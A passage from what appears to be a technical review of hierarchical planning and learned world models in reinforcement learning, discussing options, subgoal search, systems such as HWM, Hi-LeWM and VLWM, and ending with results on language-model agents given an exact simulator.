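Most of the successful examples so far depended on someone knowing that doorways matter. Researchers have proposed many rules for finding options automatically, such as looking for states that often occur on successful attempts, that connect different parts of the environment, or that the agent has rarely seen. Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) proved in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of sweeps, even when every action's outcome is certain. No known method solves all NP-hard problems efficiently, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

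Their proof uses a simple kind of map, such as one with five starting points and two hubs. Points 1, 2 and 3 are one step from hub A, and points 3, 4 and 5 are one step from hub B. Each hub is two steps from the goal, so value iteration needs three sweeps. To finish in two, each starting point needs a neighbouring hub with an option that goes straight to the goal. An option could also start from the point itself, but it would serve only that point. Here the planner needs options at both hubs. With hundreds of hubs and overlapping neighbourhoods, choosing the fewest hubs that serve every starting point is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard.

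Repeatedly adding the best remaining option doesn't always produce the best set. Jinnai and colleagues give a six-state example where the best single option isn't part of the best pair. They describe an efficient algorithm that, when outcomes are certain, finds a set at most about $\log n$ times larger than the smallest one, where $n$ is the size of the problem. No efficient method can do substantially better in the worst case unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in a large, well-studied class has an efficient solution. But the algorithm takes more computation than solving the original planning problem, so it is mainly useful for judging other methods.

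In a four-room grid, the best options that Jinnai and colleagues found by exhaustive search started close to the doorways. A simple rule that looks for states on many shortest paths did almost as well when only a few options were needed. A set of options can be useful without being the best, and good ones are easy to spot in an environment with rooms and doors. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which presents the same results, notes that they cover only value iteration and so capture only part of what it means to speed up planning. The results also assume that option models take no computation to obtain.

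Finding the best options for a single task is NP-hard, which makes it harder than the planning problem itself, since value iteration solves that in time polynomial in the number of states. It therefore makes no sense to look for the best options when there is only one task. Finding them for many tasks is also NP-hard, so an agent has to rely on regularities in its environment instead.

*When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) shows that, in deterministic environments with sparse rewards, options improve learning less when solutions are less compressible, meaning harder to describe briefly. The corridor's solution is highly compressible, since "five steps forward, four times" describes all of it. No option can shorten a safe's random 20-digit code in this way, because a long sequence of digits from one code is unlikely to recur in the next.

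### What the coarse model has to describe

The options described so far start and end in ordinary states, such as cells in a grid. A robot with cameras and a dozen joints has far too many states to plan this way, and LeCun's proposal depends on models that leave out detail. The difficulty is deciding which details the planner doesn't need.

In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) derive the symbols a planner needs from the options themselves, which they call skills. Suppose a robot plans to go to a door and then open it. The plan works if the second skill can start from every state in which the first might end. To check this, the planner needs a description of where each skill can start and what it changes. It can represent each relevant set of states by a symbol, such as "within reach of the handle" or "door open". Their earlier paper, *Constructing Symbolic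 Representations for High-Level Planning*, showed that symbols for the skills' preconditions and effects are both necessary and sufficient for high-level planning. The planner can ignore the colour of the door and the exact angle of the robot's elbow unless some skill depends on them.

The robot can translate the resulting description into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and give it to an existing planning program. This supports the argument from the Bellman equation, since an ordinary planner can use the coarse model once it is right. But the model also depends heavily on what the robot can do. If the robot learns to use a key, the model must include whether the door is locked and where the key is. If the robot's arm breaks, the model no longer needs to include the position of the handle.

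Konidaris and colleagues assume that the agent already has its skills. An agent that has to learn everything must learn its skills and its coarse model together, because it can't tell which skills are worth having until it can predict how they fit together over a long task, and it can't tell what the model should predict until it has the skills. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes Skipper, a system that works on both parts. It automatically divides a task into smaller ones and attends only to the parts of the environment relevant to each. Zhao reports that this makes long plans more effective and more robust when conditions differ from those in training.

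## Learned world models at two time scales

A robot that sees through a camera has to learn from recordings what to represent and which sequences of actions to group into options, because it has no map of rooms and doorways to build them from.

LeCun proposes learning this with a hierarchical joint embedding predictive architecture, or H-JEPA. As in LeWorldModel, each level has an encoder and a predictor, and it predicts embeddings instead of images. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023), a set of lecture notes on the proposal, explains this choice. When several futures are possible, a model that has to predict a single image learns to predict their blurry average.

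The top level plans by searching for abstract actions that lead to the goal, and the states it predicts along the way become subgoals for the level below. LeCun described this design in a position paper with no experiments. Later systems have each implemented part of it.

### Director and THICK

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced Director, an agent that learns hierarchical behaviour directly from images. Its world model predicts only one step at a time, and the hierarchy is in its policies. Every eight steps, a policy called the manager picks a goal. A second policy, the worker, picks the primitive actions and earns reward in training for bringing the state close to that goal. Both policies learn from rollouts in the world model, and neither searches when the agent acts.

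A goal is a world-model state made up of 1,024 numbers. Choosing that many numbers at once would be hard for the manager, so Director learns to compress each state into eight symbols with eight possible values each. The manager then chooses from about 17 million codes.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to use its own camera to find a target in a maze. It had 3,000 steps and earned reward only while touching the target. Director learned to do this in all four mazes. DreamerV2, a flat agent that also trains its policy on imagined rollouts, succeeded only in the smallest. Hafner and colleagues did not build a world model that itself makes longer predictions, leaving that to future work.

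*Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics* (Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues, 2024) introduces THICK, a world model of that kind. Training penalises every change in one part of the low-level state, the context, so the context tends to change only at important moments, such as when the agent picks up a key. The high-level model predicts the state and action just before the next change, the time until then, and the reward the agent will collect on the way. An option's model predicts much the same quantities, but with THICK nobody has to define the options.

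The researchers used the two-level model in two agents. In THICK Dreamer, a flat policy picks every action, and the long-range predictions only help estimate the values that the policy learns from. THICK PlaNet has no policy. It uses Monte Carlo tree search over the high-level predictions to pick a subgoal, then the cross-entropy method to pick the primitive actions.

THICK Dreamer did at least as well as DreamerV2 on a set of dungeon games. In a game with a corridor of adjustable length, its advantage tended to grow as the corridor got longer, until neither agent found the reward. THICK PlaNet earned more reward than its flat counterpart on three simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards or long horizons. It did no better on a short task where the reward guided every step.

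Gumbsch and colleagues also retested Director on a game where the agent has to step on coloured pads in the right order. Director had beaten a flat agent at this game in the original experiments, but it no longer did when every agent started with a million steps of exploration data. The researchers suspect that Director's earlier advantage came from better exploration, as Nachum and colleagues had found for other hierarchical agents.

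### Searching at both levels

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, comes closer to his proposal. Its system, HWM, learns world models at two time scales and searches at both. It needs no rewards or policy.

| System | Reach of a single prediction | How it picks subgoals | How it picks primitive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | One step | Learned policy | Learned policy |
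| THICK Dreamer | Up to the next change of context | Has no subgoals | Learned policy |
| THICK PlaNet | Up to the next change of context | Search | Search |
| HWM | One step (low level) or many steps (high level) | Search | Search |

HWM starts from an ordinary world model with an encoder and a low-level predictor, $F^{(1)}$, which estimates the next embedding from the current one and a primitive action. A high-level predictor, $F^{(2)}$, then learns from recordings of earlier behaviour:

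1. The training program picks a few frames of a recording as waypoints. For a robot arm, these are the start and end of a segment up to four seconds long and a random frame in between.
2. The encoder turns each waypoint into an embedding.
3. An action encoder compresses all the primitive actions between two waypoints into a macro-action, which for the arm consists of only four numbers.
4. The high-level predictor estimates the embedding of the next waypoint from the earlier waypoints and macro-actions. Training adjusts the predictor and the action encoder together to reduce the error.

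Suppose the arm now has to move a cup onto a stand, and its only instruction is a picture of the finished scene. The planner encodes the current view as $z_1$ and the picture as $z_g$. The high level then searches for a sequence of $H$ macro-actions, $l_1$ to $l_H$, that minimises

$$\left\| z_g - F^{(2)}(l_{1:H};\, z_1) \right\|_1$$

This is the distance between the goal and the last waypoint that the high-level model predicts, which the planner calculates by adding up the absolute differences between the two embeddings. The first waypoint on the best path, $\tilde z_1$, becomes the subgoal. It might represent the gripper closing around the cup. The low level then searches for a sequence of $h$ primitive actions, $a_1$ to $a_h$, that minimises

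$$\left\| \tilde z_1 - F^{(1)}(a_{1:h};\, z_1) \right\|_1$$

The arm carries out the first action, the camera takes a new picture, and both levels plan again.

Both objectives use the same embedding space, so the low level can use a high-level prediction as its target without translating it. But this makes the high level coarser only in time, and it still represents as much detail as the low level. LeCun intended higher levels to leave out detail, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer or more open-ended tasks may need such abstraction.

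### Results on a robot arm, Push-T and mazes

Zhang and colleagues added a high level to three existing world models and compared each with a flat planner that used the original model. The maze layouts did not appear in the training data.

| Task | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Robot arm: pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Robot arm: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
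| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Maze, 5 to 8 cells to the goal | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, 9 to 12 cells | 84% | 95% |
| Maze, 13 to 16 cells | 44% | 83% |

HWM helped substantially with distant goals but little with nearby ones. Its success rate still fell as goals got farther away, and pushing a block for 75 steps is a short task compared with cooking dinner.

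Each of the two objects had 50 robot trials, but these were five repeats of the same ten setups. The repeats nearly always ended the same way, so they provide less evidence than 50 independent trials would. With the cup, HWM succeeded in all five repeats of six setups, four repeats of one, one repeat of another, and none for the remaining two. If each setup counts as one case, and success means succeeding in most repeats, HWM succeeded in seven of ten, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%. The flat planner failed in all ten setups, so HWM was clearly better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

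A robot can also do fairly well on these tasks without explicit planning. Zhang and colleagues tested $\pi_{0.5}$-DROID, a policy that maps camera images and a written instruction directly to movements. It succeeded 68% of the time with the cup and 36% with the box. The comparison is rough because the policy had an extra camera and far more training data, and its goal was given in words instead of a picture.

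HWM also needed as little as a third of the flat planner's planning computation in Push-T and the mazes. But Zhang and colleagues note on the project's website that the efficiency results they highlight are not the ones with the highest success rates. In the settings for the farthest Push-T goals, HWM starts with about 240,000 predictions per plan and the flat planner with 300,000. Half of HWM's predictions come from a model with three times as many parameters, so HWM's total computation may be no smaller than the flat planner's.

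### What the hierarchy repaired

HWM makes fewer predictions in a row, searches over fewer numbers and gives the low level a nearer target. Any of these could explain the improvement, and some of the paper's other experiments help separate their effects.

In one experiment, a low-level and a high-level model of an arm predicted recorded movements up to two seconds ahead. To reach two seconds, the low-level model had to make 16 predictions in a row, while the high-level model made only one. The low-level model was more accurate up to about one second, and the high-level model was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds. A coarse model therefore reduces compounding error, but only over longer stretches.

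The flat arm planner looked only six steps ahead, or three-quarters of a second. Over that time, the low-level model made the better predictions, so compounding error is unlikely to be the main reason the flat planner never moved a cup. A more likely reason is that the arm has to reach for the cup before carrying it, and reaching takes the gripper away from its position in the goal picture. Over six steps, the planner gets a better score by moving the empty gripper straight to that position.

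Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing the subgoals by hand. For each setup, they prepared a picture of the gripper at the point where it should grasp the object. The system first planned towards this picture and then towards the final one.

| Planner | Subgoal | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | None | 0% | 0% |
| HWM | Predicted by the high level | 70% | 60% |
| Flat | Made by hand | 80% | 80% |
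| HWM | Made by hand | 80% | 80% |

This oracle test of subgoal choice shows that the flat planner's world model was good enough for the task once the planner had the right target, and that the second level then added nothing. The paper lists only one planning horizon for the flat arm planner, so the subgoal probably changed its planning objective and little else. Subgoals still help only if the agent can reach them. Octo, a policy that also works from goal pictures, succeeded only 20% of the time with the cup and 10% with the box when given the same hand-made subgoals.

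HWM's coarse world model found subgoals by itself that were nearly as good as the prepared pictures, and a supporter of LeCun's view can fairly reply that no person will be there to prepare pictures. This result is probably the best evidence so far for hierarchical world models, but it supports them as a source of subgoals, which could also come from a policy or a person. It doesn't show that the flat planner failed because it predicted badly.

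HWM also has more parameters than the flat systems, so Zhang and colleagues tried larger flat models.

| System | Parameters | Push-T, 50 steps | Push-T, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 44 million | 55% | 17% |
| Flat | 98 million | 35% | 15% |
| HWM | 94 million | 78% | 61% |

Adding parameters didn't help the flat planner, and made it perform worse at 50 steps. This rules out size as the explanation, but not prediction error, since a larger model doesn't necessarily make better predictions. Running the flat planner with a perfect simulator would have tested the role of prediction error directly, though Psenka and colleagues' results already suggest that search is part of what makes Push-T difficult.

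In the same comparison in the mazes, the small flat model reached 63% of the most distant goals, but in the main results, a flat model of about the same size reached 44%. HWM reached 83% in both, so its advantage is either 20 or 39 points, depending on which flat baseline is right.

The strongest evidence about search comes from an experiment on macro-actions. In the mazes, the high-level model normally receives eight numbers that summarise ten primitive actions. Zhang and colleagues replaced this summary with the full sequence of ten actions. The planner still made one long prediction where the flat planner made ten short ones, but it had more numbers to search over. Success fell from 95% to 52% at medium distances and from 83% to 37% at the longest. Both results were worse than the flat planner's, so longer predictions alone did not help in these mazes. The high-level model may also have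 predicted less accurately from the longer input, so search may not account for the whole drop.

HWM's success on the most distant maze goals also depended on the spacing between waypoints. It reached 50% of these goals with waypoints six steps apart, 77% at ten steps apart and 75% at fourteen.

On the arm and in Push-T, HWM's search has another advantage: it starts from what people or other agents have done before. The system stores the last 4,096 macro-actions from training. The high-level planner draws its first candidates from a distribution with the same average and spread, and limits each number to the range that covers the middle 96% of the stored values. This limits model exploitation, since the high-level model has learned little about macro-actions outside that range. The planner therefore mostly considers movements similar to those in the recordings, while the flat planner starts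 from random ones. Gao and colleagues found that starting a flat search from past demonstrations could greatly raise success on some tasks, so part of HWM's gain may come from its starting point rather than from the second level.

### Longer predictions without a second level

*Beyond the Next Step* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends a world model's predictions further ahead without adding a second level. Its variable-length world model, VLWM, modifies LeWorldModel, the system that failed to reach distant goals in TwoRoom. A single predictor takes the current embedding and a list of actions, of any length up to a limit, and estimates the embedding after the last action.

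Training starts with jumps of one block, or five steps, each made in a single prediction. It then adds longer jumps, one block at a time, up to five blocks, or 25 steps. When the planner evaluates a candidate plan, it can cover the 25 steps in one jump or divide them into several. Du and colleagues tried equal jumps, random ones, and long jumps followed by shorter ones. VLWM's longer jumps shorten the chain of predictions, but the planner still searches over all the primitive actions, so the search is as large as before. In every case, it compares the last predicted state with the final goal and sets no subgoals.

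| Task | Model | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | 88% | 58% | 34% | 36% |
| TwoRoom | VLWM | 96% | 80% | 70% | 68% |
| Push-T | LeWorldModel | 90% | 46% | 12% | 8% |
| Push-T | VLWM | 94% | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | LeWorldModel | 74% | 44% | 46% | 42% |
| Cube | VLWM | 74% | 54% | 54% | 50% |

These figures somewhat overstate VLWM's performance, because Du and colleagues report the best way of dividing the plan for each task and distance. The average gain over LeWorldModel is 13 percentage points, but it drops to 9 when the best single method is used throughout. That method makes long jumps followed by shorter ones, with at most three blocks per jump. The agent had only 50 steps to act, even when the goal was 100 steps away in the recording. In those cases it could succeed only by finding a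 quicker route than the recorded one, so some failures may just mean that it ran out of time.

Du and colleagues conclude that training on single steps was the bottleneck, because errors compound over long rollouts. They show a 100-step rollout in TwoRoom in which LeWorldModel's predicted path never goes through the door. But the planner looked only 25 steps ahead, which LeWorldModel covered in five predictions. Singh had also traced the TwoRoom failures to the score, not the predictor.

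Some of VLWM's success may come from a better score. Its encoder trains together with its predictor, so learning to predict further ahead also changes the embeddings and the distances between them. In Push-T, Du and colleagues found that a simple readout could recover the block's angle slightly more accurately from VLWM's embeddings than from LeWorldModel's. Testing VLWM with only single-block predictions would help separate the effect of a better score from that of longer jumps. If it still beat LeWorldModel, the gain would have to come from something besides longer jumps, but the published comparison doesn't include this case.

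VLWM gained 8 points on Push-T goals 75 steps away, while HWM gained 44. This fits the view that HWM's smaller search and nearer targets matter more than its longer predictions. But the comparison is loose because the two systems started from different world models, and HWM had 125 steps to reach those goals instead of 50.

Du and colleagues see one advantage in having no second level. HWM's high level can predict a waypoint that looks close to the goal but that the agent cannot reach, and the low level will still plan towards it. Adding the same hierarchy to another world model carries the same risk.

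## Subgoals: how high-level search can pick bad targets

A useful subgoal lies on a path to the goal, is reachable by the low level, and is close enough for the low level's planning horizon. Suppose the delivery robot has a parcel for an office behind a locked door, and its low level can plan about ten steps ahead. The far end of the corridor is easy to reach but may be in the wrong direction. The other side of the door is on the way, but the robot has no key. The reception desk, where someone could hand over the key, is on a path to the office and reachable, but if it is 40 steps away, planning a route there will be about as hard for the low level as planning one to the office itself.

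A subgoal can lie between the current state and the goal and still be a bad target. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (Xiang and Liu, 2026) tested subgoals spaced evenly along a straight line from the current embedding to the goal's embedding. On four simulated tasks, a planner that aimed at these points succeeded at most 4.7% of the time, while a flat planner succeeded 18% to 47% of the time. Many points on such a line probably match no real state, which is similar to what You and colleagues argued about distances between embeddings.

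How far ahead a subgoal is set also matters. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that looked five steps ahead and reached its goals 30% of the time. When the researchers replaced the final goal with the state that an expert had reached five steps later in the same episode, success rose to 76%, and every episode that had succeeded before still did. Subgoals 20 steps ahead helped less. Planning 30 steps ahead towards the final goal succeeded 47% of the time. With the same kind of subgoals, an untrained predictor succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes, so the low-level planner still needed a trained world model. A model that is reliable for five steps can therefore guide a much longer task if something supplies a good target every five steps.

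### A second level that made planning worse

*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) introduced Hi-LeWM, which adds a second level to LeWorldModel, the small world model from the TwoRoom experiments. The original encoder and predictor stayed unchanged, and the new high level was trained like HWM's, with macro-actions of 32 numbers each. Hi-LeWM searches with the cross-entropy method at both levels, and the low level uses the first state predicted by the high level as its target.

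On Push-T, the flat planner reached 94.0% of goals 25 steps away, 52.7% at 50 steps and 18.0% at 75. Adding a second, higher level of planning lowered these figures to 89.3%, 38.7% and 15.3%. Too little search can't explain the drop, because at 50 steps the high level alone could try 60,000 candidates per plan, while the flat planner tried 9,000.

To find the cause, Caselli and colleagues replaced the high level's subgoals with true future states from the recordings. Success at 50 steps rose to 73.3%, so the low level could usually follow a good target. Bad subgoals were the largest problem, but the low level still failed about a quarter of the time without them.

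They then compared two ways of choosing macro-actions for a two-stage plan. The first used macro-actions that had led to the goal in a recording, and the second used those the search preferred. The table shows the mean squared error between the high-level model's predictions and the recorded states.

| | Macro-actions from the recording | Macro-actions chosen by search |
|---|---|---|
| First predicted state (the subgoal) | 0.081 | 0.347 |
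| Second predicted state | 0.216 | 0.011 |

With the recorded macro-actions, the error started small and grew, as one would expect of a rollout. The first state in the search's plan was much further from the recorded one, yet the plan appeared to end almost exactly at the goal, with about a twentieth of the error of the plan that had really worked. The score depends only on the last state, so the search can accept any first state that makes the second look good, even though the agent steers towards the first. A route planner with this fault might end the first leg of a trip in the middle of a lake because the second leg then appears to arrive exactly at the destination.

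The large first error could also mean that the search found a different, equally good route. But Caselli and colleagues also trained a decoder to turn embeddings back into pictures. It produced clear pictures from ordinary predicted states but blurred ones from the search's subgoals, with the agent and the block hard to locate. Together with the low success rate, this suggests that many of these subgoals matched no position the agent could reach.

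### Keeping the search close to real behaviour

In training, the high-level model only sees macro-actions that encode real stretches of behaviour. An unrestricted search can try any 32 numbers, including combinations that no real behaviour would produce. Caselli and colleagues therefore changed the search and left the world model alone:

1. Encode many action sequences from the training recordings and store the resulting macro-actions.
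2. For each candidate plan, draw a stored sequence at random and alter it slightly.
3. Run the cross-entropy method as usual, but refit only the alterations, and draw new stored sequences in each round.

They also tried two ways of following the plan. With online planning, the high level searches again at regular intervals, and the low level receives only the first subgoal of each new plan. With staged planning, the high level searches once at the start, and the low level pursues each subgoal in turn for a fixed time.

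| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Unrestricted search, online | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Unrestricted search, staged | 90.7% | 42.0% | 15.3% |
| Restricted search, online | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| Restricted search, staged | 70.7% | 64.0% | 22.0% |

At 50 steps, the hierarchy beat the flat planner only when it restricted the search and committed to the resulting sequence. At 75 steps, committing to the sequence made the restricted planner worse.

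Caselli and colleagues suggest that repeated searches can disrupt a good plan, for example by switching to another route halfway. Committing to the first plan avoids this, but it also prevents the high level from correcting a bad plan. The staged planner used two subgoals for both the 50-step and 75-step tasks. If they were evenly spaced, each stage of the 50-step task would cover 25 steps, and the flat planner rarely fails at that distance. Each stage of the 75-step task would cover 37 or 38 steps, so the high level would have to predict further ahead and the low level would have to reach a more distant target.

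The hierarchy beat the flat planner by 11.3 points at 50 steps and 14.7 at 75, but this advantage is probably somewhat overstated. At these distances, Caselli and colleagues report the best of eight settings for each version of the hierarchy and the best of three for the flat planner, and the hierarchy also did more searching. The restriction was less useful on a second task, moving a cube. With goals 75 steps away, it raised the hierarchy's best result only from 66.7% to 69.3%, while the flat planner reached 53.3%. When the high level planned two macro-actions online instead of one, the restriction lowered success from 58.7% to 42.7%.

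Another way to restrict the search is to give it a fixed list of macro-actions. Hi-LeWM with a learned list of 128 reached 34% of the 75-step Push-T goals, compared with 20% for the comparable version without a list. A list of 16 gave no improvement, perhaps because it left out too many useful movements. Using a list requires retraining the high level, while the restricted search works with the existing model.

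Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, build the restriction into the high-level model. This model takes the current state and a list of random numbers and generates a state that the agent should be able to reach within a set number of steps. The planner searches over the random numbers, so in principle it considers only reachable subgoals. Zhou and colleagues still had to penalise unusually large numbers, because the search could otherwise use them to produce unrealistic jumps. They call these false shortcuts "wormholes".

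### Errors that new experience doesn't correct

Policies can exploit errors in a high-level world model, just as search can. In *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024) trained world models and policies at two time scales, with each high-level action standing for several primitive ones. On four tasks, the system at best matched a flat version. The researchers traced at least part of the problem to exploitation of the high-level model.

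The clearest case is a simple navigation task in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for entering a circular region, and the episode then ends. Along parts of the region's edge, the high-level model predicted the reward but not the end of the episode, so the high-level policy learned to stay there and collect the imagined reward several times. In the real environment, the agent headed straight for the region and then jittered around its edge or moved away.

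When Schiewer and colleagues gave the high-level model actions from recorded behaviour, it predicted the reward and the end of the episode in the same places. It predicted them in different places only when the high-level policy had chosen the actions. A test on recorded behaviour would therefore not have revealed the fault, just as the small errors on recorded macro-actions did not reveal the problem with Hi-LeWM's search.

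A flat agent usually corrects such errors as it learns, because it tries the false shortcut and the failure becomes training data. In the navigation task, the share of imagined episodes with impossible repeated rewards soon fell to a low level for the flat agent but stayed much higher for the hierarchical one. Schiewer and colleagues suggest that the high-level policy can choose a macro-action that the encoder would never produce from real behaviour. After the agent acts, the encoder assigns a different macro-action to what it actually did, so the one that led to the false prediction may never appear in the training data.

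A fixed list of macro-actions would avoid this exploitation, since there would be real examples of each one. But Schiewer and colleagues found that their system generally performed poorly with such a list. They demonstrated the exploitation directly only in the navigation task. In the other three tasks, they showed that the high-level policy led the model into unusual states, which makes exploitation possible but doesn't establish that it happened.

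### Predicting subgoals without a search

If the high level predicts a subgoal instead of searching for one, search can't exploit errors in its world model. In *FF-JEPA*, Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) trained a network on successful Push-T demonstrations to predict the state 25 steps later. The network receives the current state but no actions or image of the goal. A planner then uses LeWorldModel to search for primitive actions that lead to the predicted state.

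This system succeeded 91.8% of the time from starting points 75 steps before the end of a demonstration, compared with 3.5% for flat LeWorldModel. It succeeded 82.4% of the time from random starting positions, where the flat planner never succeeded. A version trained on only 200 carefully selected demonstrations reached 76.2%.

These results are not comparable with Hi-LeWM's. The block's target position was always the same, and an episode counted as a success once the block was there, wherever the agent ended up. The network had learned what usually comes next when someone completes this task, and it has no input for a different goal. Some of its subgoals left the agent out of the scene. Others looked correct, but the agent drifted away, and Masip and colleagues suspect that these targets were too far from the agent's current position.

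Xiang and Liu took trained HWM models, replaced the high-level search with a small network, and froze everything else. The network receives the current state, the goal and the number of high-level steps remaining. The coarse world model takes the network's output in place of a macro-action and predicts the next subgoal. They trained the network to make the predicted states match those in a recording, including the intermediate states. Hi-LeWM's search had no such requirement on its intermediate states.

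| Task | High-level search | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 51.3% | 70.4% |
| Push-T | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| FourRoom (navigation) | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 35.3% | 71.1% |

Both columns use the same coarse world model, so on three of the tasks the model could support much better plans than the search found. The search started from macro-actions typical of the training data and kept each number within their range, so limiting each number separately is not always enough. In one test on Cube, the replacement network had to produce a macro-action of four numbers, as the search did, and it reached 73.3%, compared with 48.0% for search with the same trained model. Good macro-actions of this form evidently existed, but the search, guided by its score, did not find them.

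Xiang and Liu also trained a network to predict the next subgoal directly, without using the coarse world model. It did about as well as the network that used the coarse model on Cube, Push-T and FourRoom, but on AntMaze it reached 59.3% against 70.7%. They ran this comparison on only one set of trained HWM models and call the AntMaze difference suggestive. The results still weaken the case that these tasks need a hierarchical world model, since a network that had learned where recorded trajectories go next could supply most of the useful subgoals.

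On Cube and Push-T, Xiang and Liu switched off a part of HWM's usual low-level score that their network could not use, which may have put the search at a disadvantage in the comparison. They made no such change on FourRoom and AntMaze, where the gains were largest.

### Plans that look bad at first

A high-level planner can also fail by discarding good plans. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm that rearranges six blocks. The world model predicts the result of one complete skill at a time, such as stacking one block on another, and a trained policy carries out each skill in 256 small control steps. The planner uses beam search. It extends many partial plans at once and keeps the 32 that look best after each added skill. The tests covered 1,400 tasks that needed between 1 and 14 skills.

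The best version used hand-written labels for its skills and hand-written rules for when each skill is possible and what it changes. For example, the arm can't move a block that has another block on top. This version solved at least 93% of the tasks at every length up to six skills. A planner that predicted individual arm movements instead of skills solved 1% of the one-skill tasks and none of the longer ones.

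Matoses Gimenez and colleagues then removed parts of the system:

- Without the rules, the planner also considered impossible skills, and success fell by 10 to 47 points.
- A version that had learned its own codes for skills, along with a filter for impossible ones, lost 2 to 13 points without the filter.
- When the arm chose at random among possible skills, with no world model to score them, it solved none of the tasks, even those that needed only one skill.

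Without the rules and the filter, the two versions performed almost equally well, so most of the hand-written version's advantage on short tasks came from information about which skills were possible. This information could equally count as part of the world model. If the model reliably predicted that moving a covered block would fail, the planner would have little need for a separate rule.

Every version became less reliable beyond six skills. For the hand-written version, this was more because the search rarely found a good plan than because the predictions were wrong. On a 14-skill task, the world model's predictions clearly separated the best plan, which ended at a squared distance of 7 to 20 from the goal, from random plans, which ended at about 300. To rebuild a tower, the arm often has to put blocks aside first, which brings the scene no closer to the goal and may take it further away.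 Beam search dropped such plans before reaching the later moves that would reduce the distance. Keeping 256 partial plans instead of 32 did not help. On one 14-skill task where the early moves did reduce the distance, the planner succeeded in 87% of trials.

The score that ranks unfinished plans by their distance from the goal limits performance on long tasks at least as much as search does, although Matoses Gimenez and colleagues conclude that search is the limit. If plans were ranked instead by an estimate of how many skills were still needed, the same beam search could keep a plan that starts by putting a block aside.

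### Which part is at fault?

In Hi-LeWM, the search chose bad macro-actions, and the high-level world model was wrong about where they led. A researcher who sees prediction as the main limit could argue that the search worked as intended, since it minimised the score. Someone who blames search could reply that the same world model gave much better results once the search stayed close to real behaviour.

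The oracle test with true future states doesn't settle this, because it replaced the high-level model and the high-level search together. The obvious next test, keeping the search and making only the high-level model perfect, isn't possible for many macro-actions because they have no true outcome to predict. A simulator can work out the outcome of any primitive action, but a macro-action is a set of 32 numbers, and many such sets are ones that no sequence of actions would produce. At best, a better model could flag these inputs as meaningless, and the planner would then have to take the flag into account.

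Xiang and Liu came closer to isolating the effect of the search, since they replaced it and kept both world models. Their gains of 19 to 36 points on three tasks are good evidence that the planner was the larger problem on those tasks. But their network had also learned, from recordings, which states tend to lead to a goal, so the comparison doesn't show how much a better search procedure would help without that knowledge.

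The score used to rank plans may be the easiest part to test on its own. Hi-LeWM's planner could keep its world model and unrestricted search, but rank plans by both how close the last state is to the goal and whether the low level can reach the first subgoal. If success at 50 steps then rose close to the 73.3% achieved with true future states as subgoals, the high-level model would already have been good enough.

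## Language-model agents: supplying the simulator, the search or the plan

The systems in the last few sections had separate parts, so researchers could replace the subgoals or the score without changing the world model. A language-model agent usually has one network that both predicts and plans by writing text. In a single passage, it may describe what a click would do, compare that with another click and choose between them, so researchers can't replace its predictions while keeping its planning.

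Researchers give a language-model agent a simulator, a search procedure or a finished plan, and measure how much it improves. The results of this oracle test can be hard to interpret because the language model still has to use what it is given. If an agent does no better with a perfect simulator, its own predictions may already have been good enough, or it may have used the simulator badly.

### An exact simulator

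*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that accept images and text, all released in 2024 or 2025. The models had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole (FrozenLake), find their way through a 3D scene (Navigation), move objects with a robot arm (PrimitiveSkill) and push boxes onto targets (Sokoban).

At each turn, an agent could act in the real environment or try an action in an exact copy of it. The copy returned the result the action would have had, without changing the real environment. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent used the copy at least once, followed by its success rates without and with access to the copy.

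| Model | Used the copy | FrozenLake | Navigation | PrimitiveSkill | Sokoban | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 36 → 39% | 26 → 24% | 32 → 22% | 0 → 0% | 27 → 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 58 → 58% | 35 → 31% | 51 → 46% | 2 → 2% | 40 → 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 86 → 89% | 66 → 63% | 11 → 19% | 3 → 0% | 41 → 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 77 → 89% | 74 → 71% | 19 → 20% | 6 → 14% | 47 → 48% |
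| Llama 4 Maverick | almost 100% | 70 → 66% | 31 → 20% | 40 → 32% | 0 → 3% | 35 → 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 59 → 55% | 55 → 54% | 32 → 24% | 2 → 3% | 42 → 38% |
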